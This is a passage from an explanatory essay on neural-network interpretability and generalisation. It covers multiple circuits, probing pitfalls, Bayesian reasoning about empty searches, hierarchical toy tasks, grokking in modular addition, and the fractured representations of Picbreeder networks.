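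A network can also handle a rare case by memorising it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) shows that, in a simple model of long-tailed data, nearly optimal accuracy requires memorising some labels. If a training set contains one photograph of a rare bird, for example, memorising its label may be the best way to classify the next photograph of that bird correctly. This is an exception to P1, unless "similar things have similar labels" counts as a regularity. The memorised label doesn't help with a bird that looks different from the one in the photograph, so P1 is most likely to hold for inputs that resemble no training example in any way the network can use.

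### One rule, many mechanisms

A network can follow a rule without having any single part that computes it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92, while another works out that it ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer for the two together to give exactly 95. Someone who found only the estimating pathway might conclude that the model was guessing. Queloz and Beckmann call this mistake the heuristic exclusion fallacy, which overlooks that a crude shortcut can be part of a sound procedure.

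Several mechanisms can also be sufficient for the same task. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves the network's behaviour on a task when everything else is switched off. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) challenges the assumption that each task has one such circuit. Its evidence includes twenty searches of GPT-2, with a penalty for reusing connections that earlier searches had chosen. Queloz and Beckmann report that the searches produced several circuits with little overlap, and that the network could do without any one of the three connections that had looked like a common core.

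The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose 20 connections contribute 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 to the score for the right answer. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, sets of these connections, but each set's total is a whole number from 0 to 210, so at least one total must come from 4,970 or more different sets. A network has far more connections than this, and its answer stays the same as long as the score is on the right side of a threshold. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, some of the sets that give the same answer share few connections.

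In small networks, researchers can list every explanation that fits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews work that did so for networks trained on logical functions such as "exactly one input is on". A single network could have several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed causal tests. Some of this variety may arise because the tests are too easy. A circuit that works when everything else is off may not be the one the intact network relies on. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) suggests using stricter causal criteria and being explicit about what an explanation is for.

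These results do not rule out a weak version of P2: if a network follows a rule over a wide range of inputs, something in its computation must produce that behaviour. But this is true of any computation, however tangled, so it gives a researcher little to look for. The argument needs a stronger version, in which the structure is compact or regular enough to recognise, and nothing in training guarantees such structure.

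### Looking for the wrong thing

A search can fail because it uses the wrong variables. Take one square of a board game. Let c be 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Suppose a network stores

s = c · p

which is 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move. When Black moves, s equals c, and when White moves, it equals −c. Over a whole game these cancel out, so a linear probe that tries to read the colour from s does no better than guessing. Giving the probe p as well doesn't help, because recovering c takes a product. This is the "exactly one input is on" problem again. A probe for "mine or theirs" would be right every time.

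Something very similar happened with a real network trained on moves in the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes how linear probes could read the board accurately once researchers labelled the pieces "mine or theirs" instead of "black or white".

The wrong variables are usually the ones people find natural. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt, 2020) argues that the field relies too much on intuition, particularly when researchers look for meanings in single units. It recommends using intuition to form hypotheses that evidence could clearly refute. Negative findings should meet the same standard. "No weighted sum of layer 6 gives the colour of the piece" is easy to test, but it is a much weaker claim than "this network has no structure", which is close to untestable.

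Ablation can also miss units that the network uses. Suppose two units detect the same condition, and the output is max(h₁, h₂). Removing either unit alone changes nothing, because the other is enough, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that the network uses neither. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that methods that change one thing and observe the output share this weakness, because they miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect.

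Activation patching finds both units, because when the condition is absent, copying in either unit's activation from an input where the condition is present changes the output. If the output is min(h₁, h₂) instead, both units are necessary, so removing either one changes the output but copying in either one alone does not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the same pattern in larger circuits. A researcher who runs only one of the tests will therefore miss a predictable kind of structure.

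Researchers can at first miss a structure in a network, as happened with one that predicts taxi routes in Manhattan. Queloz and Beckmann recount that Vafa and colleagues trained it in 2024 on lists of turns. It nearly always chose legal turns, but some of its routes implied streets that could not exist, and it handled forced detours badly. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it was far from having recovered the real street map. In 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas extracted a faithful map from its activations. They traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on the map, which worked on familiar kinds of route but became unreliable on longer journeys and detours. Someone who had expected the network to fail on unusual routes because it lacked a map would have predicted the failures correctly but misidentified their cause.

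### Four meanings of "no structure"

P4 is the least controversial premise, since researchers know what their own search turned up. But "we found no structure" can describe four situations, which lead to different expectations:

| Situation | What to expect on new data |
|---|---|
| The network has no general rule | Failure where no training example is close enough |
| The search found no rule | It depends on how often the search finds rules that exist |
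| There is a rule that people cannot name | Possibly as good as with a readable rule |
| There is a rule for only part of the data | Success on that part, and probably failure elsewhere |

It is very hard to show that a large network has no general rule, because there are too many possible rules and too many ways to carry each one out. Researchers nearly always report only that a search found none.

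A network could learn a rule that nobody can name. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) mentions a network given 100,000 pseudo-random binary digits and trained to predict the next. Pseudo-random digits follow an exact rule, but they look random to anyone who doesn't know it. If a network learned to exploit part of that rule, a researcher would have no concept for what it had learned.

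In a more practical case from neuroscience, a less readable model generalised better to a different kind of input. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) compares generations of models that predict how cells in the eye respond to pictures. The early models added up the light in different parts of a cell's field of view. A scientist could tell roughly what they would predict without doing the calculation, which is Chirimuuta's test of whether a model is intelligible. They worked for dots and bars but not for natural scenes. A convolutional network predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well even when trained only on video of random noise, which the earlier models could not do, but nobody could state the function it had learned. Chirimuuta adds that intelligibility depends on scientists' skills and background, so a model that is unreadable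 now may become readable later.

Rules that cover only part of the data are probably common. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Llama 3 does arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, each active only for a limited range of numbers. A probe's average accuracy can hide this kind of structure. If a layer encodes a yes-or-no property perfectly for 10% of inputs and not at all for the rest, a probe will be right on about 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55% of them. That is only slightly better than guessing, though a probe restricted to the right 10% would make no mistakes.

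### Is a patchwork a kind of understanding?

Philosophers disagree about how to describe networks that work in pieces. Freeborn proposes a definition of understanding that does not depend on human psychology. A system understands some property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, and the system can use the model to make roughly correct predictions. Stable rules, such as those that turn a board position into a network's input, must also connect the model to the target, but a person need not be able to read the model.

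Freeborn separates understanding from memorising partly by compression. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L is the length in bits of the shortest description, and L(D | H) is what remains to be described once H is known. A list of the first million even numbers takes a million entries, but "double each number from one to a million" takes one line. For a network that only memorises, the description keeps growing with every new example.

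By this standard, Freeborn thinks that networks often do understand things, but mostly through a patchwork of locally reliable mappings instead of a few general principles (the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis). Flexible networks can fit their data with a patchwork, gradient descent tends to find one before anything more unified, and once the loss is low there is little pressure to reorganise. In one of Freeborn's examples, a model learned from Tycho Brahe's observations to predict the position of Mars in the sky directly from the date. It captured the planet's recurring motions, but nothing in it corresponded to an ellipse. A second version did recover the shape of the orbit, with an eccentricity of 0.096 against a modern value of about 0.093, but only because Freeborn had built in the assumption that the orbit was elliptical.

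*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) divides understanding into three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if a single feature unites many appearances of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects features into facts, and principled understanding if a compact circuit replaces a collection of memorised facts. Only principled understanding matches the general rule in P1. A network without such a circuit may still generalise to a new description of a familiar bridge, since that requires only conceptual understanding.

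In their 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann reject the word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken. They say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning mechanisms that reflect the relevant structure of the problem. The case must activate these mechanisms correctly, and they must control the output. Different cases may rely on different mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "localisation fallacy" for inferring that a model doesn't understand some inputs because one sound circuit, found on other inputs, is idle on them.

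A model can also have the right structure without reliably using it. Some language models contain a circuit that correctly classifies logical arguments by their form, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the statements can override it. Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish how deep a model's understanding is from how strongly that understanding controls its behaviour. Finding the right structure establishes at most how deep the understanding is.

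For generalisation, the disagreement over "fractured" matters less than which inputs each mechanism in the network covers. If several mechanisms cover the same inputs, one can take over when another fails, and the network should be more robust. If each covers its own region, success in one region is little evidence of success in the next, and the network may fail suddenly at a boundary. Failure to find a single general rule is compatible with both arrangements.

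### How far an empty search should move us

The argument is easier to assess if we treat finding nothing as evidence and calculate how much it should change our minds. Let R be the claim that a network uses a general rule. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that our method shows a structure if there is a rule, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that it appears to show one if there isn't. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a rule after finding nothing:

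P(R | nothing found) = P(R)·(1 − d) / [P(R)·(1 − d) + (1 − P(R))·(1 − f)]

Suppose that we start undecided, with P(R) = 0.5, and that the false-alarm rate is 0.1. These numbers are only for illustration. If the method detects 60% of real rules, the result is

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31

If it detects only 20%, the probability hardly moves:

| Detection rate | Probability of a rule if we find nothing | Probability of a rule if we find a structure |
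|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.67 |

With a weak method, finding structure is much more informative than failing to find it. At a detection rate of 20%, finding it raises the probability that the structure is present by 0.17, while failing to find it lowers that probability by only 0.03.

Repeating the search helps if the methods fail for different reasons. If five independent searches each detect 20% of rules and all find nothing, the probability that a rule is present falls to about 0.36. But five probes for the same badly chosen concept would miss the same rules, so the last four would add almost no evidence to the first.

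Other evidence can outweigh a search that finds nothing. If a network has already done well on inputs far from its training data, we might set the initial probability of a rule at 0.9 instead of 0.5. Finding nothing with the 60% method would then lower it only to about 0.8.

We still have to connect whether a network has a general rule to how it behaves. Suppose that on some set of unfamiliar inputs, a network with a general rule has a 20% chance of failing and a network without one has an 80% chance. Before the search, the chance of failure is 50%. Finding nothing raises it to 62% with the better method and 52% with the weaker one. If the new inputs come from a region that the training data cover densely, both kinds of network might have a 3% chance of failing, and then the search doesn't help us predict how the network will do.

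This argument depends on the detection rate, which researchers rarely know for the network they are studying. To estimate it, they have to test their methods on networks whose rule they already know.

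## Tasks whose right internal structure is known

For some artificial tasks, researchers can specify in advance what a good representation would look like, because they chose the rule that connects inputs to answers. A useful baseline is a task with no such rule. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned one of the ten labels to each training image in CIFAR-10, then trained standard image classifiers on them. The classifiers learned the assigned label of every training image, but on new images they did no better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. Classifiers of the same design did well on new images when trained on the true labels.

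When training images have random labels, a network can fit them only by memorising, since nothing in an image predicts its label. The conclusion of the argument from missing structure is therefore certainly true of these networks. Any general rule that a method appears to find in them is a false alarm, so researchers could also use them to measure the method's false-alarm rate. To measure its detection rate, researchers need tasks with a known rule that networks do learn.

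### Labels that unfold level by level

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of such tasks called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each class label expands into a short list of high-level features, each of those expands into lower-level features, and so on down to the symbols that the network receives. A picture of an animal might similarly break down into a face, a body and a background, and the face into eyes, ears and a mouth. Every label and feature has several possible expansions, which the researchers choose at random and then keep fixed for the whole task. The program that generates the data picks one of these at random each time it expands a label or feature.

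Here is a small task of this kind:

| Symbol | Possible expansions |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | AB, CA |
| Class 2 | BC, BA |
| A | xy, zz |
| B | zx, yy |
| C | xz, yx |

Class 1 might expand into AB and then into either xyzx or zzzx, since A can be written as xy or zz. The pairs xy and zz are synonyms, meaning that exchanging one for the other never changes the label. No two features share an expansion, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from the four letters to the class.

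Comparing an input with its nearest neighbours is a poor way to solve this task. The inputs xyzx and zzyy both belong to class 1, although they differ in every position. The inputs yxxy and zxxy differ in one letter but belong to different classes.

A learner that doesn't know the rules can find the synonyms by counting how often each pair of letters occurs with each class. The class is always 1 when the second pair is zx or yy, always 2 when it is xz or yx, and equally often 1 or 2 when it is xy or zz. Pairs with matching proportions are probably synonyms. Once the learner has replaced each pair with a single symbol, the input is half as long, and the same procedure works on the next level.

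This takes enough examples for the differences in the counts to stand out from chance variation. One such task has 8 classes and 3 levels, with 8 different symbols available at each level. Every label and feature has 8 expansions of 2 symbols each, so an input has 2³ = 8 symbols. Generating an input takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 expansions, each chosen from 8, so the 8 classes have 8 × 8⁷ = 16,777,216 possible inputs in total.

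Three of those choices lie between the label and any particular pair of symbols at the bottom, which makes 8³ = 512 chains of choices. They lead to 64 possible pairs, so on average 8 chains lead from a given class to a given pair. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about √8, or 35% of the average. This variation is the signal that the learner needs. In a training set of P examples, a given pair appears in a given position and class about P/(8 × 64) times, and the chance error in that count is about its square root. The error is as large as the signal when

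P/512 = 8, so P = 4,096

With fewer examples, chance hides the differences. In general, for n_c classes, m expansions and L levels, the number of examples required is about

P* ≈ n_c · m^L

In this example, 4,096 training inputs are one in every 4,096 of the possible inputs.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks one layer deeper than the hierarchy and recorded how many examples the networks needed to bring the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. These numbers followed the formula closely over a range of tasks. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible inputs, a number that quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. Deep networks also needed impractically many examples when the researchers trained them in a way that left their hidden layers almost unchanged.

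To look for the expected structure inside the networks, the researchers measured how strongly each layer reacts to an exchange of synonyms:

S = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² ÷ average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

Here f(x) is the layer's list of activations for the input x, x′ is the same input with every pair replaced by a random synonym, and y is an unrelated input. A layer scores 0 if the replacement doesn't change its activations, and 1 if it changes them as much as switching to an unrelated input would. The score fell sharply at about the same number of training examples as the test error did. In the task with 8 classes, the layers from the second onwards stopped distinguishing the lowest-level synonyms, those from the third onwards stopped distinguishing the next level's, and so on.

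This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because once a layer has removed the difference between two synonyms, the rest of the network has to treat them alike.

In the task with 8 classes, every sequence of eight symbols is a possible input, so the data do not lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Training examples with similar inputs often have different labels. If the network interpolates, it therefore does so in its hidden layers, where inputs that differ only by synonyms have nearly the same representation.

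Training may not find a rule even when the data follow one. Suppose class 1 could expand only into AB or BA, and class 2 only into AA or BB. Each feature would be equally common in each position in both classes, so counting features could not tell the classes apart. This is the "exactly one input is on" problem with letters. Cagnetta and colleagues built larger tasks with the same property at every level. Deep networks whose layout suited the hierarchy did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

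### Many small functions in place of a large one

According to *Foundations of Deep Learning* (Poggio, 2023), hierarchical tasks are manageable because they are compositionally sparse. A function is compositionally sparse if it breaks down into smaller functions that each depend on only a few variables, and if the number of smaller functions does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, the task with 8 classes needs 16,777,216 entries as a single table. Working upwards through the levels takes seven steps, each combining two symbols using a table of 64 entries, so 448 entries are enough.

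Poggio proves that a smooth function is compositionally sparse exactly when it can be computed in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Almost anything a practical computer program can do is therefore compositionally sparse. The theorem helps explain why deep networks of reasonable size can represent so many tasks, but it has little bearing on P2, the premise that a network applying a regularity carries a corresponding structure, because it does not show that training will find a sparse solution or that the solution will be unique. For example, we can check whether the number of ones in a list is odd by combining the entries two at a time in any order, and each order gives different intermediate results.

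Poggio conjectures that training leads to good generalisation if the network's connections match the way the function breaks down into parts. In the tasks without correlations, the connections did match and the networks still failed. These results seem to count against the conjecture, but they may not refute it, since Poggio has in mind training that also penalises large weights.

Two proofs from 2026 show that training can succeed under certain conditions. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, show that gradient descent can train a deep convolutional network on these tasks one layer at a time, with roughly m^L examples. The label has to correlate with the lower-level features, as in the counting argument. They also point out that no learner can in general recover the exact rules from inputs and labels.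 Their network learns substitutes that are good enough for the next layer. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that layer-by-layer training also works on another class of hierarchical tasks for residual networks, in which each layer adds an update to its input. Neither proof covers training all the layers at once, which is the usual practice.

Other extensions make the data more like language. In the original tasks, every expansion has the same length, so a network never has to infer where one feature ends and the next begins. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) allows expansions of two or three symbols, so the letters "abc" might be a single feature, or "ab" might be one feature and "c" the start of another. The paper extends the counting argument to this case, and the amount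 of data that convolutional networks and transformers needed grew as predicted. With three levels, a network designed around pairs and triples needed far fewer examples than a transformer, and an ordinary convolutional network fell in between. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that convolutional networks improve faster with more data than transformers do on the original kind of hierarchy.

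The prediction target matters even more. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) compares networks that predict missing symbols, as language models do, with networks that predict their own internal representations of the missing parts. With v symbols at each level, m expansions per symbol and L levels, recovering the hierarchy below the label takes about v·m^(L+1) examples when predicting symbols, but about v·m³ when predicting representations, however many levels there are. For 16 symbols and 8 expansions, predicting symbols takes 65,536 examples for three levels and 33.6 million for six, while predicting representations takes 8,192 in both cases, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. This is because a high-level feature correlates only weakly with any single distant symbol, but strongly with the neighbouring feature at its own level.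 Two networks trained on the same data can therefore differ greatly in how much of its structure they learn.

### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with the result wrapping around at 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose quickly to nearly 100%, a late generalisation called grokking.

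The researchers worked out how the trained network adds. It first places each number on a circle by converting it into a cosine and a sine:

a → cos(wa), sin(wa)

b → cos(wb), sin(wb)

The frequency w is 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The network then combines the two points with the school formulas for adding angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

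sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

On a 12-hour dial, for instance, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°, which is the position of 2. Angles repeat every 360°, so no separate step is needed to subtract 12.

Finally, the network scores every possible answer c with

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

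This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer. A single circle would leave the network prone to mistakes, because with k = 14 an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

Several tests showed that the network uses this method. Removing any of the five frequencies from its outputs made its predictions much worse. Removing everything else from the outputs reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harming the predictions. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with values from short formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3%.

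### Structure before success

Once they knew the five frequencies, the researchers looked for them in earlier versions of the network using two measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its outputs, and shows how well the circular method works by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, and shows how well the network does without the method.

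For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. During this period, the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the circular method. Test performance improved suddenly only afterwards, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared.

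Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, seems to have caused the change, because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does. These networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, although other researchers have seen grokking without it. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (*Are UFOs Real?*, 2026) made grokking happen more than ten times sooner on a related task by also rewarding regular activations.

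The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Varma and colleagues tested this explanation. A network needs larger weights to memorise more examples, but the weights it needs for a general method stay the same size. On a small enough training set, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the general method, and a network that has already grokked should lose its general method if it continues training on such a set. Varma and colleagues confirmed this prediction and called the effect ungrokking.

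For thousands of passes, the network contained a growing structure for the right rule but still did badly on new sums. Someone who could see the structure would have had good reason to expect improvement. But the measures require the five frequencies, which the researchers got from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that such measures usually come from analysing the end of training and are then applied to earlier stages. A researcher who examined the network at pass 5,000 without knowing what to look for might well have found nothing, and would have been wrong to conclude that it would never generalise.

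### Clocks, pizzas and cosets

Later researchers disagreed about whether all networks that learn modular addition use the same method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the clock and described an alternative, the pizza. In the pizza method, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

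The second factor is a direction that depends only on the sum. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints for 1 + 1, 8 + 6 and 9 + 5 all lie on the same line through the centre, and that line corresponds to the answer 2. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, like finding the right slice of a pizza. The clock method has to multiply activations, which attention can do, whereas the pizza method needs only absolute values. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

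The pizza method has a weakness. Numbers on opposite sides of the dial have their midpoint at the centre, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 look the same although the answers are 8 and 10. The two methods therefore make different predictions about the score for an answer c:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Zhong and colleagues tested this on a transformer whose attention they fixed at a constant value. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula 75%. The network got only 33% of sums right with a single circle but all of them with six, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. As the researchers moved attention from constant to normal, networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock.

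Many networks used neither. By a fairly strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained placed the numbers on circles, as did between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers. Others placed them along lines or more complicated curves in three dimensions and still got every held-out sum right. The researchers did not work out how those networks add.

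*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact form, a few remainders identify a number. For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. Since 113 is prime, it has no useful exact cosets, but each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on it, and several circles combined leave only one.

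In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers examined two of Zhong's networks, a supposed clock and a supposed pizza. They grouped the hidden units by frequency and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, the inputs formed almost the same flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. The pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong described it, does not arise naturally.

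There is a similar disagreement about how networks combine two reorderings of a list into one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the account of Nanda and colleagues to these tasks, with tables of numbers in place of angles. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explains them through cosets instead. For example, the 24 possible reorderings of four cards divide into four cosets of six, according to which card ends up last. A network can find the combined reordering by working out a few facts about it, such as which card ends up last.

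These disputes are partly about how much detail a description should include. Everyone agrees that the networks use the way the numbers wrap around, which is the regularity that matters for getting new sums right. The finer details help predict mistakes, since only the pizza method has trouble with opposite numbers. They also matter to anyone searching a network for a particular mechanism, because the network may use a different one that works just as well.

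### New combinations of familiar parts

A representation can have exactly the right parts and still not support the right conclusions about new cases. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) prove this for kernel models, which use a fixed measure of similarity. They assume a very tidy representation, in which the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then equally similar to a blue circle and a red square, and less similar to a blue square.

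For inputs with two components, Lippl and Stachenfeld show that the model's output for a training input has the form

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term belongs to that particular combination, and lets the model fit any training data at all, including random labels. For a combination that was not in the training data, this term drops out:

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

On new combinations, the model can therefore only add up a contribution from each part. This is enough to add the values of two symbols. It is also enough to infer that A ranks above C, given that A ranks above B and B above C, because the model can give each item a score and subtract one score from the other.

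It is not enough for deciding whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and B are in one group and D and E in another, and a positive output means "same group". The outputs for the pairs (A, B) and (D, E) should be positive, and those for (A, E) and (D, B) negative. But if all four pairs are new,

f(A, B) + f(D, E) = f₁(A) + f₂(B) + f₁(D) + f₂(E) = f(A, E) + f(D, B)

The same total would have to be both positive and negative, so the model gets at least one of the four pairs wrong, however much other data it is trained on. For the same reason, a single weighted sum cannot detect that exactly one input is on.

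With more than two components, the model can also reuse smaller combinations from training. In an example from Lippl and Stachenfeld, a context signal determines which of two features matters. A model trained on each feature in each context can in principle handle new pairs of features. It may still fail if it ties part of an answer to a particular training combination, because that part is missing when the combination is new. It may also fail by relying on a feature that happened to go with the right answer in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the theory described the behaviour of convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on tasks that a kernel model can solve in principle.

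The strict limit applies only while the representation stays fixed. A similar argument shows that a model of this kind cannot learn modular addition from symbols that are all equally dissimilar. Transformers can learn it because training moves the symbols onto circles or other curves, where some numbers are more alike than others. So finding that a network represents "colour" and "shape" separately is not enough to predict that it will handle new combinations, because that also depends on what the later layers can do with those representations.

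### From made-up tasks to natural data

These experiments support P2 for tasks where only the rule gives reliable answers on new inputs. Networks that solved the hierarchical tasks had layers that ignored synonyms, and the modular addition network failed without its five frequencies. The experiments give much weaker support for P3, the premise that our methods would probably show such a structure. Suppose a researcher had treated circles as the sign that a network can do modular addition. If all of Zhong's one-layer networks had learned to add, the detection rate would have been about 34%. With the false-alarm rate of 10% from the previous section and a starting probability of 0.50, finding no circle would lower the probability of a rule only to 0.42. About one in ten of the deeper networks had circles, so finding none there would barely change this probability.

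P2 is harder to rely on for natural data than for these tasks, because a photograph rarely has just one regularity that leads to the right label. Texture, background and shape may each predict the label most of the time, so a network can do well on new photographs without the structure that a researcher considers correct. The bracket networks in the first section could similarly have learned either of two rules. The artificial tasks also test only in-distribution generalisation. The held-out sums use the same 113 numbers as the training sums, and the hierarchical test inputs follow the same rules as the training inputs, so neither experiment shows what the networks would do if the rules changed.

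Cagnetta and colleagues try to connect their model to real images. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, and if its images had 3 levels with between 5 and 15 expansions per feature, the formula would give between 1,250 and 33,750 training examples. Modern networks need a number in that range, but the range is wide and the number of levels is a guess. The relationship between synonyms and generalisation is easier to test, and Cagnetta and colleagues suggest doing so in language models by exchanging real synonyms and measuring whether the hidden layers respond.

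## Two networks that draw the same skull

Nobody knows what a good internal representation of a photograph would look like, so it is hard to say whether a tangled one is worse than it needs to be. A comparison is possible for a few simple pictures. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examine two networks that draw the same skull, one from a website where people bred pictures and the other trained by gradient descent. The skulls look identical, but the networks' hidden layers are very different. Kumar and his co-authors conclude that a network can perform perfectly with a bad representation, and they suspect that large AI models have the same hidden weakness.

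### A network that is a picture

Each of these networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates (each between −1 and 1), the pixel's distance from the centre, and a constant. It returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness, and running it on every pixel produces the picture. We can view a hidden unit in the same way, by colouring each pixel according to the unit's activation there. One image can therefore show the unit's activation on every input, whereas a language model has too many possible inputs to list.

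The units use a mixture of functions, including sine waves and bell curves. Some of these build in a regularity. A unit that computes

2·exp(−x²) − 1

has the same activation at x and −x, so the left half of its pattern mirrors the right half. A later unit that takes its input only from units like this will be symmetrical too.

On the website, Picbreeder, a visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then produced the next 15 by combining the parents' networks and changing them at random. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. The networks started very small, and an algorithm called NEAT occasionally added units and connections. Many users had no target in mind. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything that looked like a skull.

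NEAT produces irregular wiring, and gradient descent got stuck when Kumar and colleagues tried to train the skull network's original wiring from random weights. So they rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary stack of layers. Where a connection had skipped layers, they added units that copy the value from one layer to the next, which leaves the computation unchanged. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. Each of the 100,000 training steps used all 65,536 pixels, with squared error as the loss.

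### What the layers show

In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear early and persist through the layers. Different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the two sides of the picture do not match until the output layer. The 12 layers before it contain many more patterns, often with fine detail that looks little like a skull.

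Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, and when they trained networks made only of ReLU units. The contrast is not absolute, since a few hidden units were fairly symmetrical in the butterfly network that Sheppard and colleagues later trained themselves in the ordinary way.

Kumar and his co-authors call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. "Fractured" means information about a single concept is split into separate pieces, so the network does the same job several times. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other. Stanley, one of the four authors, gives examples from the body in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*. A face would be fractured if its left and right sides came from unrelated sets of genes, and a body would be entangled if lengthening an arm also made the nose grow. The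 opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart.

The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce the first kind of representation. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues for a similar conclusion from theory alone.

### Changing one weight at a time

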